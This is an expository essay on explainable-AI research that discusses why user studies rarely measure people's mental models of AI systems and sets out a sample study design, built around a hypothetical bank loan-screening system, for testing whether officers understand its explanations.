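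AI updates are perhaps the clearest case. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion study also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that people can perform worse when their AI is replaced with a more accurate one. This happens when the new version makes mistakes on inputs where people have learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

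In the earlier example, the bank's system switched to using average income over the year. At the original branch, the new version is now right about all 12 seasonal workers, but it wrongly passes five applicants whose pay has recently fallen, because their average is still high. It is right about 90 applications, up from 85. Those 90 include 80 of the 85 that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 94 per cent.

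| Officer's response to the update | Points |
|---|---|
| Keeps checking seasonal workers | 152 |
| Accepts every output | 200 |
| Checks the six applicants whose pay has recently fallen | 276 |

If Ines goes on as before, her earnings fall from 252 to 152 because she accepts the new mistakes. If the bank tells officers that the system uses average income, Paul can work out both changes. Ines never knew about the payslip, so the same message may mean little to her.

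Bansal and colleagues propose training new versions to avoid new errors on inputs the old version got right. This would protect Ines as well as Paul, though it might make the new version somewhat less accurate. It may also be the more practical answer for a large neural network, whose developers often can't explain in one sentence what an update changed.

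## Why so few studies measure mental models

Perhaps one user study in eight elicits a mental model, although users' beliefs about a system can make a large difference once the cases or the system change. Researchers have suggested many reasons, but the most relevant surveys ask about evaluation or research with people in general, not about mental models. This section calls a proposed cause "documented" if researchers reported it in a survey or somebody counted it in published papers, "argued" if people who know the field propose it without such data, and "inferred" if it only follows from what the work involves.

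A shortage of money could easily explain why most XAI papers contain no user study. It doesn't explain as well why researchers who have already recruited 100 people ask them whether they trust the system rather than how they think it works.

### An old complaint about the concept

Complaints that mental models are hard to define and measure predate most XAI research. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed work in fields from process control to physics teaching and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. In many cases, "mental model" seemed to be just another word for knowledge. They warned that if the term means only that, research can only conclude that people have to know something to do their jobs. They proposed that a mental model is whatever lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing,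 and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this definition didn't fully separate mental models from other knowledge.

They also doubted the methods. A researcher can assume that a plant operator holds a certain model, calculate how well someone using it would perform, and adjust the assumptions until the result matches the operator's actual performance. But a match doesn't show that the operator thinks this way, because there are endless imperfect models and another might fit just as well. Asking people directly is also risky. In one study they cite, process control operators' explanations of what they would do didn't match what they did.

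Rouse and Morris thought that asking people about their mental models works best when a task makes them reason explicitly, such as assembling something from instructions, and that inferring a model from behaviour works best when people have little choice about how to act. Neither method suits lending well if Ines judges many applications by feel and can overrule the system. Rouse and Morris also conjectured that something like the uncertainty principle in physics applies to mental models, so that the more precisely a researcher establishes what someone believes now, the more the questions disturb what that person will believe next. For example, an interview might lead Paul to notice the payslip.

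*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* says that mental models are hard to measure in general, and cites Staggers and Norcio's 1993 observation that most researchers only inferred them from differences in performance, for example between novices and experts. Staggers and Norcio's definition of a mental model, "an internal mental representation created by system users", is broad. *A Library or Just Another Information Resource?* (Makri, Blandford and colleagues, 2007) quotes it alongside others and mentions an earlier suggestion that definitions fall into at least three classes: collections of knowledge, metaphors and analogies, and descriptions of processes. An officer who thinks of the screening system as a strict old bank manager has a mental model if metaphors count, but perhaps not if only descriptions of processes do.

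The terms are still unsettled. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, complain that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking". They add that interviews, prediction tests and drawings rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

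Researchers have documented the confusion, but the claim that it discourages measurement rests on argument alone and looks weak. Trust questionnaires mix perceived predictability, understanding and liking, yet nearly half of user studies measure trust. Sanchez and colleagues report that use of the mental model concept in research on people and AI has grown steadily since 2018, so the old critiques haven't deterred everyone from using it.

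### No answer key

Researchers can collect trust ratings without checking them against a correct answer, but to score users' beliefs about a system they need an accurate account of how it works. Nobody can write a complete one for a large neural network. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, explains that such tasks draw on many capabilities at once, so even the developers struggle to establish a system's limitations, and that standard evaluations mostly report overall accuracy. The researchers altered the colours in the pictures to gain at least some control over those limitations.

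An explanation can't fill the gap, because its faithfulness is hard to establish. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same explanation method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. In its survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods, eight said they had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

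A good list of correct beliefs about a model can also go out of date. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that explanations may become stale and misleading when the data and the model change over time, and the same would be true of the list.

These arguments come from researchers who have faced the problem, and they are convincing for beliefs about how a system works but less so for beliefs about its outputs. A researcher can score a prediction test just by running the system, even if nobody can explain its answers. Scoring beliefs about the error boundary also requires the right answers to the task, which developers usually have for their test data.

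Researchers can also check some beliefs about how an AI system works one at a time. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If this is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. A researcher could test the belief in a few minutes by asking the agent to open one of the files, without needing a theory of the agent's neural network.

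### What a mock-up can show

Many researchers write the system's behaviour themselves so that they have correct answers to mark users' predictions against. Suppose the bank replaces its screening system with a large neural network, and the developers want to know whether rule-based explanations help officers. They build a mock-up that looks like the network but rejects every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. They can then mark every prediction immediately, invent applicants for whom Ines's and Paul's beliefs predict different decisions, and choose where the system makes errors. Every explanation is also true, because they wrote the rule it describes.

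Using a mock-up is convenient, but it limits what a study can conclude. Suppose the real network's decisions match the 40 per cent rule for only 85 out of 100 applicants. An officer who learned the rule perfectly would predict every decision the mock-up made, but only 85 per cent of the network's. The study would show that people can learn a short rule from a true explanation, but not whether a short rule describes the network well or whether the 15 exceptions include the worst mistakes. Those may be the hardest parts of explaining a neural network.

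The participants and tasks may be unrealistic too. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) classifies 69 per cent of the studies it reviewed as tests of general concepts for explanations. Most of these used fictional or illustrative scenarios, and the review describes them as often methodologically sound but remote from real applications and real users. Pičulin and colleagues similarly say, in their position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that most of the 607 papers they analysed did little to reflect real users and the setting in which they would work.

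Researchers who use a mock-up of an AI system decide how it behaves, so they already have the correct answers for a test of users' understanding. If a lack of correct answers were the main obstacle to measuring mental models, studies with mock-ups would test understanding routinely. Many of the 107 experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed had no working AI, yet at most 18 per cent of the 107 tested whether people understood the system. This suggests that the main obstacle is something else, but it is only an inference, because Reinhard and colleagues don't report how many of the tests used mock-ups. Some mock-ups also show only one invented decision, which leaves users nothing further to predict.

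Some studies use a compromise between a script and an opaque network. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* took a neural network that recognised objects in videos and added a simpler probabilistic model that reasoned about its output. The researchers could produce good explanations from the added model while still testing people on a working system. The altered pictures in *The Illusion of Competence* are another compromise. Both approaches leave some of the system's behaviour unexplained, but they give researchers more information about the system than an unmodified network would, and more relevant results than a script would.

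### Time, money and tests that don't travel

The best evidence on practical obstacles comes from a neighbouring field, AI safety and ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that research with people was valuable but said they lacked time, money and access to participants. Many also described tension with mentors and institutions. Most respondents came through a single conference, and the interviewees were probably more interested in such research than their colleagues. Still, the obstacles seem likely to be much the same in XAI. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023), written by researchers who had run user studies of XAI methods on real tasks, says that the studies take a lot of time and that rigorous evaluation is hard.

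Stefanowski describes one such study, in which his student Zofia Frackowiak compared three methods that highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced an image classifier. Based on a pilot, she chose ten animals that almost everyone recognises, such as pandas and zebras. The three methods' highlights looked so different that pilot participants found them confusing, and she had to convert them all to one format. In the final survey, 148 people looked at up to six explanations of each photograph and picked up to two they thought were best. One of the methods, ProtoPNet, received 1,045 points, and the other two received 763 and 643.

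The survey measured which explanations people preferred. Adding a prediction test would have been difficult because the classifier was very accurate on the chosen animals. Anyone who recognised a zebra could have predicted that the classifier would label it "zebra". Choosing easy pictures made the survey fairer to people with no expertise, but made the pictures nearly useless for finding out what people believed about the classifier.

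Testing beliefs also takes more time and money, though how much this influences researchers is inferred. Suppose the bank tries out an explanation on 100 people recruited online. A satisfaction questionnaire takes each person about two minutes, or a little over three hours in total. A prediction test with 16 questions at 30 seconds each, given before and after the explanations, adds about 27 hours, which comes to $400 at $15 an hour. If everyone also writes an account of the system and a coder spends ten minutes on each, the coding takes another 17 hours.

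These demands are real, but they don't rule out measuring mental models. Longer sessions may be a bigger problem online, where people have little reason to work hard at an unfamiliar system. The crowd workers in Chromik and colleagues' experiment spent far less time on the explanations than people who had a moderator.

The need to write new questions for each system is probably harder to avoid than the obstacles above. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports this problem for a tool that helps people judge whether an AI system treats groups fairly. The researchers found no validated instrument for testing people's mental models of fairness measures. Existing questionnaires about explanations varied widely in their scoring and were closely tied to particular settings, and they knew of no shared guidelines for writing new ones.

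They built their own test from factual questions, predictions of the system's behaviour and requests for explanations in people's own words. Other researchers could reuse that mixture, but not the specific questions. Guidance on methods has also begun to appear, including a review of 88 studies that Sanchez published with Oleksandra Vereschak and Ophelia Deroy in 2026.

### What researchers can publish

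Researchers can evaluate an explanation without human participants, for example by computing how closely an explainer matches the system. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) sets out the arguments for this approach. It saves time and money, suits methods that aren't ready for users, and avoids experiments that would be unethical. Small changes in settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge.

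Leading machine-learning conferences accept XAI papers that have no user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 XAI papers from three of these conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked, so the percentages are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, but describe this as anecdotal.

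None of this shows that reviewers penalise research with people. Pičulin and colleagues argue that reviewers should give good user studies more recognition and rely less on computed metrics. They also found that existing studies are weak and that most don't discuss their limitations. Discussing limitations adds almost no expense, so money can't be the whole explanation. Lack of training in research with people is another plausible one. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued such work less and collaborated less often with other disciplines, and attribute much of the disagreement over methods to unfamiliarity.

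Some researchers may be putting off tests with people until their methods improve. Even *Explainable AI* (Miller et al., 2017), which criticises the field for neglecting such tests, says that behavioural studies will "(eventually)" be necessary. Delay is sensible for a rough prototype, but when most papers propose a new method, researchers can easily move on to another before anyone tests the previous one.

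Another suggested reason is that the people who pay for XAI want trust and adoption. Trust is a common aim. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents named it as a goal of their explanations, the same number as named understanding patterns in data. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

The survey didn't ask who had set these goals, so the influence of sponsors is inferred. A company that sells screening systems to banks has a reason to prefer a study showing that officers trust its product. But according to Shymanski and colleagues, at least one major sponsor, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, listed both users' mental models and their satisfaction among the measures of a good explanation in its XAI programme.

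### When understanding is not the goal

Researchers are sometimes right not to measure mental models. If a bank tells an applicant to cut monthly debt payments to 800, the applicant needs that advice to work, and the bank can check whether the applicant passes next time after following it. It doesn't matter whether the applicant could predict the outcome for other applicants or explain how the system uses income.

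Information can also help people decide without telling them anything about the AI. The bank could show officers each applicant's average income over the year beside the latest payslip. Paul might then approve loans for more seasonal workers, seeing that they can afford them, without knowing which figure the system uses. AIhub's article recommends looking beyond explanations of the model in roughly this way, after finding that popular XAI methods didn't improve people's performance on the tasks that had motivated those methods. A test of officers' beliefs about the system wouldn't show whether such a display had helped them decide.

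*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and the post's author, argues that explanations are a means to an end. The paper criticises methods that describe how a model turns inputs into outputs without much thought about how anyone will use the description. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise want studies with people to measure performance on a specific task rather than whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying, but they accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself.

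Rouse and Morris might have partly sympathized with this view. They concluded that nobody would ever capture a person's "true" mental model, and advised researchers to ask what was useful for designing systems and teaching people. But they wanted better research on mental models, not less, and complained that the field produced conjectures faster than it tested them.

Measuring decisions instead of understanding is defensible only if researchers claim no more than they measured. A team that reports better lending decisions doesn't need to show that loan officers understand the system. If its paper also calls the explanations "understandable", or says that they teach officers when to overrule the system, better decisions aren't enough evidence, because decisions can improve for other reasons.

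### Which causes matter most

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Why most XAI papers have no user study | Why user studies leave out mental models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is vague | Vagueness documented, its effect argued | Little help | Weak explanation |
| Nobody has a full reference account | Argued | Little help | Good explanation for beliefs about workings, weak for predictions |
| Mock-ups show too little behaviour | Inferred | Little help | Explains some studies |
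| Time, money and access to participants | Documented in AI safety and ethics, argued in XAI | Strong explanation | Weak explanation |
| Longer sessions and coding | Inferred | Little help | Explains some studies |
| No test transfers between systems | Argued | Little help | Strong explanation |
| Papers can succeed on computed metrics | Documented at three conferences | Strong explanation | Little help |
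| The goal is trust | Goal documented, its effect inferred | Little help | Strong explanation |
| Sponsors prefer trust and adoption | Inferred, with one counterexample | Unclear | Unclear |
| The goal is better decisions | Argued | Little help | Good explanation, and often a good reason |

Explainable AI has few user studies because studies with people are slow and costly, and researchers can publish without them. Both reasons apply in other fields too. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, researchers in medicine, privacy and security told Suh and colleagues that developers in their fields also often don't test systems with people.

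Once a team has recruited participants, however, it has already paid most of those costs. Adding a ready-made trust scale then takes two minutes, while testing beliefs requires new questions, an answer key and probably some interviews to find out what people might believe. If the team's stated aim was trust, it has little reason to do the extra work. This seems the most likely reason user studies leave out mental models, but it rests more on how the studies are done than on what researchers have said about their choices.

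Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies, of which 57 didn't measure a mental model. To find out why, someone could fairly easily ask the researchers behind those 57 whether they had considered measuring one, what had stopped them, and whether they would have used a suitable test if one had existed. If most replied that they had never thought of it, better tests alone wouldn't change much.

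## How to test whether an explanation has been understood

Suppose the bank starts printing a reason under each of the screening system's decisions. Applicant A's form now reads: "Rejected. Monthly debt payments are 50 per cent of the income on the latest payslip. The limit is 40 per cent." The bank wants to know whether its officers have understood the explanation. That could mean they understand the text or that they now understand the system, and the bank needs different questions to test each.

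### Understanding the explanation and understanding the system

An officer understands the explanation if she knows what she can conclude from it and what it leaves open, while she understands the system if her beliefs about it are true. Ines could repeat the text under A's decision word for word and still think the real reason was A's low income.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested how well people understand explanations of an AI's scores for credit card limit increase requests. Some of the 316 participants saw how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. They then answered ten questions about new applicants. The explanations contained the answers to four of these, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the explanation got 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions right,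 but recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

In an earlier interview, one participant saw that three facts had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that the values of those facts were too low. By that reasoning, applicant A should take on more debt.

Another group could first question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show and offered a different explanation that could. This group recognised 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. They also got more of the answerable questions right (80.4 per cent), so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But they spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of the gain.

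A "cannot tell" option makes sense only in questions about the explanation, because the system will either pass or reject an applicant regardless of the text. The bank should therefore ask about the explanation with the text in view, ask about the system with the text hidden, and report the two scores separately.

### Before recruiting anyone

The bank first has to state which belief the explanation should change. It could say that officers will expect the system to decide by the ratio of debt payments to income, not by income alone. That would correct Ines's mistake, and it is more useful than "officers will understand the system better," which is too vague. The bank could add that officers will know the income comes from the latest payslip, which Paul doesn't know. The text doesn't mention seasonal workers, so officers would have to work out that problem for themselves.

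Next, the developers write the reference account and check the explanation against the system. They could take 200 rejected applications and lower the debt payments to just under 40 per cent of the latest payslip. If the explanation is faithful, the system should now pass all 200. If only 170 pass, the explanation leaves something out, and the bank should correct it before testing anyone. The developers should also change facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as employment history, and confirm that the decisions stay the same.

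Without this check, the bank couldn't tell whether an officer with false beliefs had misread the explanation or believed a false one. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by explaining only models simple enough to read directly.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much an inaccurate explanation matters. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a wavy line as A or B. The AI based its choice on one short stretch of the line, which contained either a peak or a valley, and a highlight showed participants where to look.

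| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so an explanation that was 70 per cent accurate was hardly more useful than one that was 55 per cent accurate. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent could have been due to chance.

### Measuring first, then assigning groups

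Officers should predict the system's decisions on 20 applications before they see any explanations. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested people's understanding beforehand. *PatchLens* (2026), which tested a tool for teaching non-experts how language models work, measured knowledge only afterwards. Its groups also differed at the start, which made the results harder to interpret. The bank should leave questions about the system's mistakes out of this first test, because they might lead Paul to think about seasonal workers.

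The bank then randomly assigns officers to three groups, which all study the same 20 past decisions for the same length of time. One group sees no explanations, one reads the real explanations, and one reads placebic explanations of about the same length. If officers who read the real explanations do better than those who saw none, but no better than those who read the placebic ones, the benefit may come from having something to read.

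Officers may not read the text at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87 per cent of the people who saw an attention test inside an explanation failed it. The researchers admit they hid the test too well. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so people had little reason to read on. The bank could record how long each explanation stays open, but it shouldn't exclude officers who skim. Some officers would skim in real use too, and removing them from one group would make the groups less comparable.

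Any screening should cover only the instructions that all participants receive, and should take place before they are assigned to conditions, as in Baer and colleagues' study. Screening can exclude many people. *CoAX* (2026), which tested predictions with and without explanations in view, excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check and kept 335.

### The test

Participants should not see the explanations during the main test. *Incremental XAI* (2024) calls what people can do without the explanation "sustained" understanding, and what they can do with it in front of them "supported" understanding. Supported understanding is easier to show, because a participant who can see the rule only has to apply it.

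| Kind of question | Example | Right answer | Ines at the start | Paul at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New application (12) | Income is 5,000 and debt payments are 2,500. What will the system do? | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| Counterfactual (8) | The system rejected C, with an income of 6,000 and debt payments of 3,000. What if the debt payments were 2,000? | Pass | Reject | Pass |
| Possible mistake (10) | The system rejected a seasonal worker with a low latest payslip. Should someone review this? | Yes | Yes | No |

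Half of the 20 predictions should be passes and half rejections. In ten of them, Ines's belief and the real rule should give different answers. She would get those ten wrong and the other ten right, the same total that someone guessing would average. The bank should therefore score the ten where the answers differ separately, because Ines would get none of them right and a guesser would average five. Paul could get all 20 predictions right before he reads anything, so only the questions about mistakes, or his written account, could show that he has learned about the payslip. Half of the questions about mistakes should show sound rejections, so that an officer who wants to review everything scores 50 per cent.

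After the predictions, officers write a few sentences on how the system decides and when it goes wrong. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, since people may guess or recognise an answer they couldn't have produced. The prediction task may hint that debts matter, but all three groups see the same hints. Two people who don't know which group each officer was in should score the written answers.

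All the groups rate their own understanding after they have answered the other shared questions and before anyone sees a score. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) asked people to rate their understanding both before and after a test, and used the later ratings in its main analysis. Officers who read the real explanations then answer the questions about the text, because answering these earlier would give them extra practice.

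Four weeks later, everyone predicts the system's decisions on 20 new applications. Nobody should see explanations in the meantime, or the bank will be measuring continued exposure as well as memory. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images alone, then with an AI's help, then alone again, and were about as accurate at the end as at the start. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged information without help after a session with an AI, and their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than at the start. Both results are reasons not to assume that an explanation has a lasting effect, though neither concerns beliefs about how an AI works.

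### How many people

Suppose the bank wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in prediction accuracy, or two questions out of 20. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × SD² ÷ difference²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 1.28 to a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With an SD of 20 points, n is 2 × 10.5 × 400 ÷ 100, or 84.

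The bank should claim success only if the real explanations beat both no explanation and the placebic text. If the risk of missing each difference is 10 per cent, the risk of missing at least one is at most 20 per cent.

The first test reduces the number of officers the study needs, because the analysis can allow for what they already knew. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bank needs 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent, as many people, which is 63 per group. If a fifth of them will miss the retest, the bank should start with 79 per group, or 237 in total.

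The SD is the least certain assumption. Baer and colleagues planned for 17.3 points, but their group with fully accurate explanations had an SD of 23.7, because some people worked out the rule and others stayed near chance. In their least accurate group it was 12.5. Assuming 20 is slightly cautious for comparing two such groups. If the SD were 23.7 in every group, the bank would need 89 people per group instead of 63, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would require four times as many people.

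The calculation also assumes that officers don't influence one another, but colleagues might discuss the explanations before the retest. The bank could prevent most discussion between groups by assigning each branch to a single group, but officers at the same branch may have similar scores. With ten officers per branch and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the bank would need 1.45 times as many officers (1 + 9 × 0.05).

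### What each pattern of results would mean

Someone who guesses on 20 pass-or-reject questions has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right, so 15 is a reasonable minimum for "good prediction".

| Result | What the bank can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rating, predictions at chance | Officers feel informed | They know what the system will do |
| Good predictions, wrong account | They can anticipate the system on cases like these | They know how it decides |
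| Right account, poor predictions | They can state the rule | They can apply it |
| Right answers about an unfaithful explanation | The text is clear | They understand the system |
| Good predictions, right account, faithful explanation | They understand how the system decides | They know where it fails, unless they also spot its mistakes |

In a study by Baer and colleagues, 37 per cent of the group with the least accurate highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people's average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of five when they had explanations, which shows only that they felt better informed.

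People who predicted the AI's decisions well often did not describe its rule correctly. With fully accurate highlights, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. They may have learned to use the highlights without learning the rule, or they may have been unable to put it into words. Scorers can also misjudge a correct description. An officer who writes that applicants must have 60 per cent of their pay left after debts has described the bank's rule correctly, but a scorer looking for "40 per cent" could easily mark her wrong.

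Conversely, when the highlights were 85 per cent accurate, nine of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted less than 80 per cent of the decisions correctly. Some may have got credit for a vague mention of "peaks". At the bank, an officer might know the rule but misjudge whether 2,300 is more than 40 per cent of 5,900. Printing the ratio on every application would help her more than rewriting the explanation.

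An unfaithful explanation does the most damage when people understand it. If the text wrongly gave A's short employment history as the reason, making it clearer would only lead more officers to believe something false.

### A version for a small budget

If money is short, the bank could drop the placebic group, the retest and the questions about the text. It would keep the faithfulness check, which needs no participants, and the first test, which reduces the number of participants needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, it would need 48 people in each. At $15 an hour, 96 people for 40 minutes would cost $960, compared with about $3,400 for the full design.

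The bank then couldn't tell whether officers were helped by the explanation's content or just by having something to read, or whether the effect lasted. If officers predicted badly, it also wouldn't know whether they had misread the text or hadn't believed it. Dropping the no-explanation group instead would be riskier, because the placebic text might distract officers from the decisions and leave them learning less than they would with no text. The real explanation would then look better than it is.

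If the bank can spare only ten officers, it should interview them before and after they read the explanations instead of comparing groups. The interviews could reveal a common misreading, but not how much the explanations help on average.

### Where published guidance differs

Much of this design follows the guidelines in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, which recommend including a group without explanations, calculating the sample size, and using both self-ratings and observed measures. They also recommend publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis in advance, as Baer and colleagues did, and recruiting people like the intended users. Computer science students, for example, would be poor substitutes for bank customers.

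For studies that compare explanations, the same guidelines suggest random explanations as a baseline. At the bank, researchers could show A the reason for somebody else's rejection. A placebic text seems safer here, because a random reason could teach officers something false and so exaggerate the benefit of the real one. The guidelines also note that predicting a system's output can be unrealistically hard in fields such as image recognition, where researchers might do better to ask which features matter. Prediction suits the bank because an application contains only a few facts.

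*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* advises researchers to choose validated measures. The bank can do that for self-ratings, but no validated questions exist about its own system. It can at least try its questions on a few officers first and remove any that they misread.

A larger disagreement is whether to test understanding at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist calls for a precisely defined goal, which this design provides, but also for evaluation on a specific task in the explanation's intended setting. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* similarly objects to testing explanations against every criterion researchers can think of, regardless of how the explanations will be used. If the bank's only aim is better lending, it should measure lending decisions. If it also wants officers to notice when the system stops working well, it needs to test their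 beliefs too.
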